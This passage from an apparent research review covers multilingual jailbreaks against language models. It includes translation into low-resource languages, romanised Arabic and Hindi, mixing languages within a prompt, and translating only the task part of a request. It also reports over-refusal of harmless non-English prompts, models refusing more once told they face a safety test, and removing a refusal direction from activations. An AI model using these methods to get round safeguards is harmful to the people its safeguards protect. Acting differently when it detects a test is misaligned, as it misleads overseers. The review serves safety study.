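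The largest gaps were most common in the lowest-resource languages. In Javanese, 44% of requests were harder than in English even after allowing for the general effect of the language, compared with 34% in Swahili and 17% to 27% in the other seven. Large gaps were also more common for physical harms such as theft and weapons than for abstract ones such as discrimination. In a test on held-out replies, the full model ranked a safe reply above an unsafe one 94% of the time. Without τ it did so 89% of the time, and a predictor given only the language did so 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The language of a request is therefore of very little use in predicting whether the reply will be safe, unless one also knows the model and the request.

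### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from what the studies count. A bypass rate that includes only requests answered safely in English can't show that a model is safer in other languages, and it can suggest a language effect where none exists. If a model gave unsafe replies at random 10% of the time in every language, about 90 of 100 requests would get a safe answer in English, and about nine of those 90 would get an unsafe one in Swahili. The bypass rate would be 10% even though switching to Swahili had no effect. This doesn't show that the 21.9% to 44.4% rates are mostly noise, but a fair test would also count requests that got an unsafe answer in English and a safe one in the other language.

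The number of attempts also matters, because a language that looks safe on average can still be useful to an attacker who keeps trying. Zhang, Patel and colleagues averaged over ten replies to each request, and found that requests in low-resource languages drew a mixture of safe and unsafe replies more often than requests in English did. Suppose a model answers every harmful request in Swahili 10% of the time, but in English always answers the same 10% of requests and refuses the rest. Both languages have the same average, but with ten tries per request an attacker would succeed at least once on about 65% of requests in Swahili and only 10% in English.

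Studies also disagree about how much translation quality matters. Marx and Dunaiski call it the critical factor. Their evidence comes mainly from multi-turn conversations, where successful English jailbreaks worked less well when machine-translated into isiXhosa (46%) and isiZulu (49%) than in the original English (73%). When native speakers corrected the opening prompt and carried on the conversation themselves, success rose by about 12 percentage points in isiXhosa and 13 in isiZulu. But it also rose by 15 points in English, where there was no translation to correct. Unlike the automated test, the native speakers could adapt to the model's replies, and this alone might explain the improvement.

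Zhang, Patel and colleagues found that translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, although some translations had serious errors. One rendered "hot-wire a car" as "warm a car", and native speakers rated 40 of 945 translations as poor or unintelligible. But the comparison was mostly between requests within a language. If all Javanese translations were slightly worse than all Italian ones, the effect would be included in γ, not in the 1%. Bad translations therefore explain some of the strangest individual results, but it is unclear how much they contribute to the average differences between languages.

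Poor translation and poor knowledge of a language can both make a model look safer. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), the attack success rate on GPT-4o Mini rose from 18% in English to 41% in Yoruba. On Aya 101 it fell by 35 points, because the model understood little Yoruba. Lack of understanding doesn't explain the Grok result, though. Zhang, Patel and colleagues found that only 2.2% of Grok's replies showed that it hadn't understood, and correcting for those replies changed the unsafe rates by less than one point.

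The choice of models probably matters most. Neuwinger and colleagues report jailbreak success rates for individual languages, and the rates for Olmo do not follow the amount of text available in each language. They are 26.8% in Belarusian, 24.4% in Albanian and 17.2% in Arabic, but 2.8% in Amharic. For Llama-3.3-70B the pattern is almost reversed, with 9.4% in Amharic and under 1% in Belarusian and Albanian. The rates for GPT-OSS-20B are near zero in almost every language, but the model also refuses many harmless requests in every language.

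National AI safety institutes found similar differences when they tested two models in ten languages. According to *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), safeguards against jailbreaks were generally weaker outside English. On at least one of the models, only about half the replies were acceptable in Japanese, Korean and Swahili, although Japanese and Korean are not low-resource languages. In Swahili the two models differed by up to 31 points. The automated judges used in these tests were another source of error. They disagreed materially with human experts in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu, according to the Frontier Model Forum's industry brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026).

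A plain translated request usually succeeds less than 10% of the time on recent commercial models, though there are exceptions. The amount of text available in a language is a poor predictor of how often requests in that language succeed. Most of these tests used models that their developers have since replaced, so they provide little evidence about the strongest current models.

### Transliteration

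Al Ghanim, Almohaimeed and colleagues (2024) tested romanised Arabic in *Jailbreaking LLMs with Arabic Transliteration and Arabizi*. They translated the 520 English requests that Yong and colleagues had used into standard Arabic, then converted the result letter by letter into three Latin forms: Arabizi with numerals, Arabizi without numerals, and a scholarly transliteration with accented letters. The Arabic word for "sweet" is "7lw" in Arabizi with numerals and "ḥlū" in the scholarly transliteration. The researchers read every reply because many were based on a misreading of the request. For example, one model answered a question about making a bomb with instructions concerning an Egyptian desert called "the bomb".

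| Form | GPT-4: refused | GPT-4: translated or misread | GPT-4: unsafe | Claude 3 Sonnet: refused | Claude 3 Sonnet: translated or misread | Claude 3 Sonnet: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Arabic | 95.2% | 2.3% | 2.5% | 99.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Arabizi with numerals | 17.1% | 79.4% | 3.5% | 44.8% | 53.5% | 1.9% |
| Arabizi without numerals | 32.3% | 57.5% | 10.2% | 60.8% | 34.6% | 4.6% |
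| Scholarly transliteration | 35.8% | 52.1% | 12.1% | 90.2% | 7.1% | 2.9% |

In absolute terms the effect is modest. Yong and colleagues had measured attack success rates of 3.7% for standard Arabic and 13.3% for Bengali on the same version of GPT-4, so romanisation made the model about as vulnerable in Arabic as in Bengali, and still far less vulnerable than in Zulu. But GPT-4 misread or only translated more than half of the romanised requests. Among replies that were either refusals or unsafe answers, the unsafe share rises from 2.6% in standard Arabic to about 25% in the scholarly transliteration and 24% in Arabizi without numerals. The requests that GPT-4 understood may have been unusual in other ways, so these shares don't predict how a model that reads Arabizi better would respond. They do suggest that poor comprehension hid much of romanisation's effect on refusals.

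Claude's high refusal rate for the scholarly form also needs careful interpretation, because at least 14% of those refusals mentioned copyright, which had nothing to do with the harm in the requests. Al Ghanim and colleagues traced some of this behaviour to particular word combinations and found that small changes to the words could turn a refusal into an unsafe answer.

Their Arabizi differs slightly from what people write. Arabic script normally omits short vowels, and so does a letter-by-letter conversion, but people typing messages usually include at least some of them. The models had probably seen less text like "7lw" than like "7elw". Genuine messages could therefore be easier for them to understand, which might lead to more unsafe answers, more refusals or both.

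Writing a language in Latin letters does not always make harm harder to detect. *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (2026) examined how consistently models label text in different forms of Urdu. Every model tested labelled romanised Urdu, and a mixture of romanised Urdu and English, more consistently than any of the other data sets. One possible reason is that romanised Urdu shares more words and tokens with English. The study used only one data set for each of these forms, and the mixed one had labels for emotion instead of harm. It also tested classification, and a model that labels a text consistently may still answer a harmful request written the same way. Together with the Arabizi results, the study suggests that the effect of romanisation depends on which script a model knows better for that language.

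### Several languages in one prompt

Translation and transliteration leave the whole request in one language. In *Code-Switching Red-Teaming*, Yoo, Yang and Lee (2024) instead mixed languages within a sentence. They gave GPT-4o each MultiJail request in ten languages and asked it to combine the versions into one. The resulting 315 prompts contain almost eight languages on average, and about a fifth of the tokens are English. This is much more mixing than people ordinarily produce. The researchers tested ten models and used GPT-4o to judge the replies. The table gives the success rates for six of them.

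| Model | English | Javanese | Mixed languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15.4% | 19.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7% | 21.0% | 26.0% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.3% | 8.9% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 16.3% | 28.6% | 33.6% |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 20.5% | 41.1% | 46.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 18.1% | 37.2% | 43.2% |

Yoo and colleagues report that mixing languages produced 46.7% more successful attacks than English. For the six models in the table, the average success rate more than doubles, from 14.2% to 30.4%. The 46.7% figure may also cover the four larger open models, which the table leaves out and which generally gave fewer harmful answers.

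Javanese alone accounts for most of that increase. This one low-resource language averages 26.0%, about 12 points more than English, and mixing ten languages adds another four. With 315 requests, a difference of five or six points on one model could easily be chance. But mixing did better than Javanese on five of the six models, even though most of each mixed prompt was in languages that the models handle better. The exception was Claude, and Yoo and colleagues suspect that Anthropic had trained it on the MultiJail requests, many of which come from a data set that the company published.

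The absolute rates look too high. The judge labeled 99.2% of GPT-4o's replies to English requests as containing a refusal and 13.7% as containing harmful content, so at least 12.8% must have received both labels. Some models do start to answer and then refuse, but this many cases in English suggest that the judge labeled replies as harmful too readily.

Yoo and colleagues tested which features of the mixture matter by generating new prompts from every possible set of two, four, six, eight or ten of the languages. They ran the resulting 160,965 prompts on GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B. Attacks succeeded more often as the number of languages increased, and even two languages worked better than one. In a separate comparison of six-language prompts, attacks also succeeded more often as low-resource languages replaced high-resource ones.

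The second comparison is more convincing because the effect of using more languages is hard to separate from the effect of which languages are used. Three of the ten languages are low-resource, and at least one of them appears in 53% of random pairs and 97% of random sets of six. Some of the apparent benefit of adding languages may therefore come from a single low-resource word in an important place. The attack also succeeded less often on five of the six models when GPT-4o made its own translations from English before mixing them. On Mistral, for example, the success rate fell from 43% to 35%. Yoo and colleagues think this is because the human translations contained more slang, which is harder to recognise as harmful.

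*Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) reports a still larger effect for mixed text. On a set of open models, success rates were about 9% in English and 69% in code-mixed text, with more than 90% in Arabic and Hindi contexts. It is hard to say why this increase is so much larger than the one Yoo and colleagues found, because the two studies used different requests, models and judges. *Code-Mixed Phonetic Perturbations for Red-Teaming LLMs* (2025) adds misspellings that follow the sound of a word, and *Minionese*, a benchmark in 18 languages, found that code-switching remained effective even with the lowest-resource languages.

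### Translating one part of a request

Mixing ten languages changes nearly every word, so it cannot show which part of a request must be in a familiar language for the model to refuse. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) divided each request into what the user wants from the assistant and the task it concerns, and translated the two parts independently.

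| Version | Example |
|---|---|
| All English | Give me instructions to bake bread |
| Opening in Spanish | Dame instrucciones to bake bread |
| Task in Spanish | Give me instructions to hornear pan |

Most of the harmful content in a harmful request is in the task. The researchers wrote the opening and the task in English, Spanish and Chinese, which gives nine combinations, and compared refusal rates on 190 harmful requests. Each difference below is the refusal rate with only the opening translated minus the rate with only the task translated, so a positive number means that the model refused less often when only the task was translated.

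| Model | Refusal, all English | Difference, Spanish | Difference, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.8% | 5.3 points | 5.3 points |
| DeepSeek | 97.4% | 5.3 points | −0.5 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 99.5% | 0.5 points | 1.6 points |
| Mistral Small 4 | 88.4% | 13.7 points | 2.6 points |

The 5.3-point differences are based on few requests. In the Spanish tests, Gemini refused 12 requests only when the opening was translated and two only when the task was. That difference would be significant in a single test (p = 0.013), but neither it nor the other two 5.3-point differences remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Mistral's 13.7-point difference did, and a second judge model put it at 12.1 points. Zhou and colleagues treat the Mistral finding as exploratory because they added Mistral and GPT-5.4-mini only after seeing the results for the first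 two models.

Averaging over all nine versions gives firmer evidence about the effect of translating the task. Translating it into Chinese lowered Gemini's refusal rate by 8.3 percentage points. Translating it into Spanish lowered Gemini's rate by 6.7 points and DeepSeek's by 6.3. All three effects remained statistically significant under the stricter correction, while translating the opening had no detectable effect on either model. Fewer refusals don't always mean more harmful answers, but on Gemini they came with more. It gave unsafe answers to 9.6% of requests when the task was in Spanish and 3.7% when the opening was in Spanish.

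This fits the idea that refusal depends on recognising the harmful words themselves, and that a familiar English opening does little to help. Length could also explain the result. The translated tasks averaged about 14 Chinese characters and the openings about six, so translating the task puts more of the prompt into another language. Zhou and colleagues could not separate the two explanations. They ran the same versions of 50 harmless requests and found no clear differences, but that sample is too small to show whether the effect is specific to harmful requests.

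## Whether the model understands the request, and what a missing refusal means

A model that stops refusing a request may still not help with it. If someone asks in Arabizi for a bread recipe ("a3tini wasfet khobz"), the model might give the recipe, make a general remark about bread, write about something unrelated or produce a string of repeated syllables. If the request were harmful, only the first kind of reply would be much use to an attacker, but many published success rates count all four as successes.

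### What different judges count as a success

In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the 43% success rate that Yong and colleagues had reported for Scots Gaelic on GPT-4. Yong and colleagues' paper showed the beginning of a reply that seemed to give instructions for making a bomb. Souly and colleagues read complete replies and found them mostly uninformative or incoherent. Yong and colleagues had set aside replies that neither engaged with the request nor refused it, so the disagreement is about the quality of the replies they counted as successes.

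One reason for poor replies is that jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training also tend to make it less capable. In two experiments, Souly and colleagues found that altering prompts as jailbreaks do made models significantly worse at responding to them. This is especially plausible for translation, since a model that is weak in a language will also give worse instructions in it.

Their alternative to counting non-refusals is a graded score. A judge model decides whether the reply refuses, then rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. With both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is

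(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A reply with a 4 for specificity and a 2 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.5. A refusal and a page of nonsense both score 0.

To test the score, the team paid five people to rate 1,361 replies to prompts from 17 jailbreak methods, including translation into low-resource languages. On a scale from 0 to 1, a search for refusal phrases rated the replies 0.48 higher than the people did on average, while the graded score rated them 0.01 higher. The phrase search also tended to rank the more effective methods lower. Its ranking had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, compared with 0.85 for the graded score.

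The choice of judge also explains why Nguyen and colleagues reported two very different success rates for low-resource languages, 96.0% and 2.7%. The 96.0% came from a keyword search, which counted a success if at least one of four translations of a request got a reply with none of the listed refusal phrases. The 2.7% came from Qwen3-30B, which graded replies using the StrongREJECT instructions, and a reply had to score more than 0.5 to count as a success. That threshold is fairly strict, since a reply with the middle rating on both scales scores exactly 0.5 and fails. A third judge, a classifier trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers, gave 62.7%. Translation ranked first of eight attack methods under the keyword search and the classifier, but last under Qwen3-30B.

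The classifier can also be stricter than the graded judge. For a method that wraps requests in a science-fiction story, the classifier found no successes, while the graded judge found 37.3%. The study has no independent labels for the individual replies, so it can't establish how often each judge was wrong. The 96.0% is clearly far too high, but the 2.7% may be too low. The 2.7% also comes from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that probably know little Zulu or Guarani, so it isn't evidence that translation is a weak attack on models that know these languages well.

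A keyword search can be just as misleading when the requests have not been rewritten. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2-7B each of 50 plain English requests 100 times. Every request drew at least one reply without a refusal phrase, so the keyword search gave a success rate of 100%. The graded judge gave a rate of 50%, and an informal reading by hand gave about 42%.

### Four outcomes instead of two

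Bin Safi sorted replies into four categories, which shows what models do when they stop refusing. The experiment used 200 harmful requests, each written in six forms: standard Arabic and Arabizi, Hindi in Devanagari and in ITRANS, and English in ordinary spelling and in leetspeak. Ten open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, produced 12,000 replies.

The three pairs help separate possible causes of poor results. A model may do poorly in Arabizi because it saw too few examples of it. Having few examples matters less for ITRANS, which follows fixed rules. Leetspeak stays in English, so a lack of training text in the language can't explain poor results there. The table gives the average share of each outcome over the ten models.

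| Outcome | Arabic | Arabizi | Hindi, Devanagari | Hindi, ITRANS | English | Leetspeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 93.2% | 25.4% | 92.5% | 31.8% | 98.0% | 47.8% |
| On topic | 5.6% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 8.7% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| Off topic | 1.2% | 64.2% | 1.4% | 57.5% | 0.1% | 51.8% |
| Unusable | 0.1% | 5.5% | 0.2% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Counting every response that isn't a refusal as a success would give a success rate of about 75% for Arabizi, compared with 7% for Arabic. But the share of on-topic answers was slightly lower in Arabizi than in Arabic, because nearly all the prompts that were no longer refused got off-topic responses instead. Only ITRANS produced more on-topic answers than the original script, by about three percentage points.

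An on-topic answer can still be harmless, such as a warning about the dangers of explosives. Bin Safi therefore had a judge from a different model family check all 548 on-topic replies for specific, usable harmful content. The judge found such content in 116, or 1.0% of the 12,000 replies. No model's rate exceeded 4.5% on any rewritten form or 5.0% on any original form. The figures for individual models imply that 50 of the 116 harmful answers came from rewritten requests and 66 from original ones. On these models, rewriting made refusals much rarer without making harmful answers more common.

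Replies were limited to 96 tokens, so some may have stopped before reaching any usable detail. In a further test with a limit of 256 tokens, five of the models gave specific harmful content in 1.5% of replies to rewritten requests, and in at most 4.0% for any one model and form. Longer replies could still contain more. The labels are also less reliable for rewritten text. When a second model judged whether replies engaged with the request, it agreed with the first on 95% of replies to Arabic but only 77% for Arabizi and 75% for ITRANS. Errors of that size could easily change a 5.0% share of on-topic answers, but they can't explain a rise in off-topic text from 1.2% to 64.2%.

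Refusal rates in Arabizi also vary widely between models, from 4% for Gemma-2-2B to 74% for Gemma-3-27B, the largest model in the study. Yet Gemma-3-27B had the highest rate of specific harmful answers in Arabizi, at 4.0%. Bin Safi suggests that still larger models, which read rewritten text more fluently, may produce fewer off-topic replies and have a more genuine safety problem. But that 4.0% is eight replies from one model, and the study includes no frontier models.

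### Testing comprehension without asking for an answer

An off-topic reply doesn't prove that the model failed to understand the request, because a model may be able to understand a text and still respond to it badly. Refusals are also a poor measure of understanding, because counting them as evidence that the model understood makes it partly circular to ask whether models refuse what they understand. Bin Safi therefore tested comprehension in two ways that don't involve answering the request.

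One is a multiple-choice test. The prompt gives the rewritten text and four possible meanings in the original script, and tells the model to identify the meaning without carrying out the request. For the bread request in Arabizi, the options might be the Arabic for "give me a recipe for bread", "give me a recipe for cake", "give me a price for bread" and "give me a name for bread". Bin Safi compares the probabilities the model assigns to A, B, C and D as its next token and takes the highest as the model's choice, without having the model write anything.

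Several controls make this harder to pass by accident:

- Small models often favour one letter whatever the options are, so each of 50 requests appears four times, with the correct option in each position once.
- The wrong options are the requests that share the most words with the correct one, so a single recognisable word is rarely enough.
- In a separate check, the text is an exact copy of the correct option. Bin Safi discards the results of any model that doesn't score above 90%, since it evidently can't handle the format. Of 18 combinations of six models and three rewritings, 12 passed.
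- A second version gives the options in English. "Khobz" sounds like خبز, so a model might match an Arabizi word to its Arabic spelling without knowing that it means bread.

The table compares how often each model chose correctly with how often it answered or refused the same 50 requests when it received them normally. A dash marks a failed format check.

| Model | Arabizi: original-script options | Arabizi: English options | Arabizi: engaged | ITRANS: original-script options | ITRANS: English options | ITRANS: engaged |
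|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 78.5% | 56.5% | 4.0% | 96.5% | 68.5% | 16.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.5% | 63.0% | 10.0% | 95.0% | 75.5% | 22.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.5% | 63.0% | 16.0% | 97.5% | 70.5% | 28.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42.0% | 50.5% | 20.0% | 55.5% | 47.0% | 32.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | – | 56.0% | 32.0% | 80.5% | 61.5% | 44.0% |

In leetspeak, the three Qwen models chose correctly 79.5% to 82.5% of the time but engaged with only 16% to 22% of the requests. Across all twelve valid combinations, the rate of correct choices exceeded the rate of engagement by 22.0 to 80.5 percentage points. With English options, the difference was 15.0 to 53.5 points.

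The smaller differences partly reflect guessing, because a model that understood nothing would still choose correctly 25% of the time. If a model either knows the answer or guesses, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy of 42% means that it knows only about 23% of the answers. It engages with 20% of Arabizi requests, so its gap nearly disappears. With English options and the same correction, the gap for Llama and Gemma-3-4B is between −3 and 14 points. The gap stays large for the three Qwen models, which know an estimated 42% to 67% of the answers and engage with 4% to 28% of the requests. The best evidence that models can understand requests they don't act on therefore comes from one model family.

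A multiple-choice test also gives the model a list of options that it wouldn't have in a normal conversation, and it may recognize the right answer without being able to produce it. Bin Safi's other test removes the options. The model has to write the request in its original script, and the result is compared with the correct text character by character. For ITRANS, five of six models produced a version that was at least half correct on more than 97% of requests, and their average similarity to the correct text ranged from 0.77 to 0.93. But a model could convert the letters without understanding the words, just as a person can learn to read Devanagari aloud without knowing Hindi. Neither test shows that the model uses the same information when it decides how to reply.

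Bin Safi also looked at individual requests, counting one as recovered if the model chose correctly in at least three of the four positions. Random guessing would achieve this about 5% of the time. The models refused 18% of the requests they recovered, about twice the 8% rate for the others. Most replies to the other 82% of recovered requests were off-topic text, so that figure is not a rate of harmful compliance.

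These results suggest that the models often fail to work out what a request means in ordinary use, even when they can do so if asked. Consistent with this, models that engaged with more of the harmless Arabizi requests also refused more of the harmful ones (r = 0.96 across the ten models). Models also often resumed refusing when Bin Safi had them decode the request before answering it.

### How much incomprehension explains

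A simpler explanation is that the models don't understand the language. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, argue this for models that accept both images and text. They sent harmful requests to PALO in ten languages and to PARROT in six. Both are open models that learned to discuss images in other languages only at the instruction-tuning stage. The models gave unsafe replies to 24% to 33% of requests in languages such as English and Spanish, while PALO did so for only 6% in Bengali and 4% in Urdu. But PALO rarely refused in Bengali or Urdu. Instead, it described imaginary pictures or repeated filler text, which the judge counted as safe. Malik and colleagues call this "safety-by-failure".

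The order was reversed on Qwen3-VL, which had multilingual data in several stages of its training. English had the lowest rate of unsafe replies (3%) and Bengali the highest (16%). Malik and colleagues conclude that a model has to understand a language before weaknesses in its safety training can show.

However, they inferred comprehension from the replies, which is risky. Qwen3-4B can usually pick out the right meaning in Arabizi, but it engages with only 4% of Arabizi requests, so its replies alone would suggest that it can't read Arabizi. PALO may well understand Bengali less well than Qwen3-4B understands Arabizi, but only a separate comprehension test could show this. The evidence that Qwen3-VL recognises harm is also incomplete. When Malik and colleagues put the harmful text inside an image, Qwen3-VL refused 4% to 21% of the requests, depending on the language, and gave unsafe replies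 to 5% to 16%. At least 63% of its replies in every language were therefore neither refusals nor unsafe.

In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tested comprehension separately by asking models to summarise in English the goal of each harmful request. Four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters identified 99.2% of the goals when the requests were in English, but between 10.0% and 48.4% when they were in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. Larger open models and closed models identified 60.1% to 94.7% in those four languages.

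In the main experiment, the models could fetch an English web page that directly helped with the harmful task before answering the request. After fetching the page, the small models gave harmful answers to 64.3% of English requests and 52.7% of requests in the four low-resource languages. The drop came from requests that the models didn't understand. Excluding copyright requests, the rate for these fell from 63.8% in English to 53.7% in the other languages, while the rate for requests they did understand stayed about level (67.9% and 71.0%). The small models looked safer because they misunderstood some requests, but more than half of their answers to those requests were still harmful, perhaps because the English page supplied the content.

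The four closed models, which included Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, instead became less safe, with their rate of harmful answers rising from 46.5% to 60.7%. They also fetched the page for 73.3% of harmful requests in Igbo, compared with 39.1% in English, while the rate for harmless requests stayed near 95% in both. Each fetch is a recorded tool call, so this comparison doesn't depend on a judge. Nawal and colleagues used automated judges for the harmful answers, and native speakers checked those judgments only in English, Chinese and Hindi.

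*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* used 400 openly harmful requests in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, a creole that shares much of its vocabulary with English. Two native speakers per language judged whether each reply showed understanding and whether it was harmful. The figures below, from a sample of about 120 replies per model and language, give the share of requests that the model appeared to understand, the share it refused and the share that drew harmful content.

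| Model | English: understood / refused / harmful | Yoruba: understood / refused / harmful | Pidgin: understood / refused / harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 98% / 69% / 13% | 92% / 55% / 6% | 98% / 67% / 12% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 50% / 47% / 18% | 72% / 1% / 41% | 55% / 37% / 23% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74% / 38% / 16% | 31% / 0% / 31% | 68% / 36% / 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% / 21% / 34% | 8% / 0% / 11% | 50% / 8% / 46% |
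| Qwen3 32B | 99% / 34% / 13% | 8% / 1% / 1% | 87% / 27% / 28% |
| Aya 101 | 68% / 5% / 60% | 28% / 0% / 25% | 52% / 4% / 48% |

Qwen3 32B has the lowest rate of harmful content in Yoruba, but it understood only 8% of the requests and refused 1%. In Pidgin, where it understood far more, the rate rises to 28%, about twice its rate in English. Incomprehension can't explain GPT-4o Mini's results in Yoruba, where it understood most of the requests, refused almost none and produced harmful content for 41%. Gemini 2.0 Flash understood 92% of the Yoruba requests and still refused more than half, so understanding Yoruba doesn't by itself make a model less safe.

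Some of the comprehension figures are odd. GPT-4o Mini surely understands more than half of English requests. Its understood and refused shares add up to 97%, so the annotators probably counted its stock refusals as not understood. They must mostly have counted Gemini's refusals as understood. Llama 3.1 8B apparently produced harmful content in Yoruba more often than it understood the request. It sometimes repeated the prompt word for word, and the annotators may have counted a repeated ethnic insult as harmful. These problems make the exact percentages unreliable but don't affect the contrast between GPT-4o Mini and Qwen3 32B.

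Two studies of stronger commercial models also find language effects that incomprehension doesn't explain. Zhang, Patel and colleagues found that Grok's rate of unsafe replies was still 6 to 9 percentage points higher in English than in low-resource languages after they corrected for replies that showed no understanding. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of their analysis using only requests whose meaning Gemini 2.5 Flash could state correctly in both versions. Gemini still refused less often when the harmful task was translated than when the opening was. The difference was 4.6 points in Spanish and 6.0 in Chinese, compared with 5.3 for both languages in the full set, and the Spanish difference was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.070). Requests that remain understandable after translation may also be unusual in other ways, so Zhou and colleagues treat this analysis only as a check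 on their main result.

Changing the characters can create the same false impression of safety. In *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning*, Habib, Habib and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain Bangla slurs and recorded whether they understood and repeated each slur. Inserting spaces within the words reduced the share of replies that repeated the slur from 92.8% to 68.7%, but it also reduced correct explanations from 89.1% to 76.2%. Habib and colleagues attribute the drop in repetition to the tokenizer, which could no longer assemble the word, rather than to restraint. Romanising the slurs also reduced comprehension, to 83.8%, but the models repeated them slightly more often (95.5%). Repeating a slur to explain it isn't necessarily harmful, so the repetition rates don't measure how dangerous the models are.

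### Refusals of harmless requests

A refusal can also be misleading, because a model may refuse a request that it has misread or that looks suspicious only in the language used. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) sent 199 harmful and 200 harmless prompts to four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. In Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada, the models refused an average of 6.9% of the harmless prompts. In English, no model refused more than 2.5%. Gemma-3-27B refused 14.5% in Kannada, one of the highest rates, and 1.0% in English.

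The models refused harmful prompts at similar rates, about 78% in English and 75% in the Indic languages. Subtracting the refusal rates for harmless prompts leaves about 76 points in English and 68 in the Indic languages, mostly because the models refused more harmless prompts in the Indic languages. This difference only approximates the harm gap, since the harmful and harmless prompts come from different collections. The judge also counted any reply without substantive help as a refusal, so some recorded refusals may be misunderstandings. A native Telugu speaker reviewed 320 of the Telugu labels and disagreed with 68, each time because the judge had recorded a refusal where the speaker saw an answer. The true rate of unnecessary refusals in Telugu may therefore be lower than measured.

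*Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), which compares models with and without safety training, also finds that this training has greater downsides for users of other languages than for English speakers. Qwen3 was an exception, but apparently only because its safety training had little effect outside English.

The wording of a test can also change these rates. When Garg and colleagues told the models that the conversation was a formal safety evaluation, refusals of harmful prompts in the Indic languages rose by 14.4 percentage points, to match the rate in English. Refusals of harmless Indic prompts also rose, from 6.9% to 11.3%. A model that recognises a safety test may therefore refuse more harmful requests during the test than in ordinary use.

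## What happens to harm recognition and refusal inside the model

A model that answers a harmful request in Yoruba may have failed to recognize the harm, or it may have recognized the harm and answered anyway, and the reply can look the same in both cases. Researchers with access to a model's parameters can look for the difference in the numbers it computes between reading the request and writing the first word of its reply. None of this work covers the strongest current models.

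### Activations, directions and scores

A language model turns each token of a prompt into a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama-3.1-8B. The list passes through a stack of layers, 32 in that model, and each layer computes something from the list and adds the result to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and they call its values at a particular layer and token activations.

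A list of 4,096 numbers is also a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. If harmful requests tend to lie in one part of that space and harmless requests in another, the line from one group to the other is a direction that tracks harm. Researchers find and test such a direction in five steps:

1. Run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones. For each request x, record the activations h(x) at one layer and one token, usually near the end of the prompt, where the model has read all of it.
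2. Average the activations of each set, and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one.
3. Divide the difference by its length. The result, v, is a direction of length 1.
4. Score any request with s(x) = h(x)·v, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products.
5. Change the score and see whether the model behaves differently. Replacing h with h − v(v·h) removes the direction, which sets the score to zero and leaves the rest of the activations alone. Replacing h with h + λv raises the score by λ.

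If a score computed from a model's activations separates harmful from harmless requests, the activations contain information about harmfulness, but refusal may not depend on it. Researchers have to remove or add the corresponding direction in the activations to test whether it does.

The following example uses invented numbers and two activations per request instead of thousands. Suppose harmful English requests average (4, 3) and harmless ones average (1, −1). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so v = (0.6, 0.8). Suppose also that the model refuses whenever the score is above 3.

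| Invented request | Activations | Score | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, in English | (5, 2.5) | 5.0 | Refusal |
| The same request in Swahili | (4, 0) | 2.4 | Answer |
| Harmless, in Swahili | (3, −2) | 0.2 | Answer |

The model answers the harmful Swahili request although its score is well above that of the harmless one. A threshold of 1 would have separated the two. Adding v once would also work, because it raises the harmful request's score to 3.4 and the harmless one's only to 1.2. Removing v from the English request leaves (2, −1.5), which scores zero, so the model would answer it. Real models have no single threshold, but refusal generally becomes more likely as the score rises.

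In this example, the model represents the harm in Swahili, but too weakly to trigger a refusal. There are two competing accounts. In one, the model does not represent the harm at all, so both Swahili requests would score about the same and no threshold could separate them. In the other, which Bin Safi gives for romanised text and leetspeak, the failure comes earlier. The model could work out what the request means if asked, but in ordinary use it doesn't, so it never detects the harm.

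### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) applied this method to refusal in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Removing the direction at every layer and token mostly stopped the models from refusing harmful requests. Adding it at a single layer made them refuse harmless ones. The prompts were in English.

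Comparing a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests mixes harm recognition with refusal, because the harmful requests are also the ones the model is about to refuse. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated the two by finding a harmfulness direction at the last token of the user's request and a refusal direction at the last token of the fixed text that follows it, just before the reply. Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request made the model treat it as harmful. Adding the refusal direction produced refusals without changing how the model judged the request. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal largely in place.

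Some later papers call the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts a refusal direction, while others call nearly the same quantity a harmfulness direction.

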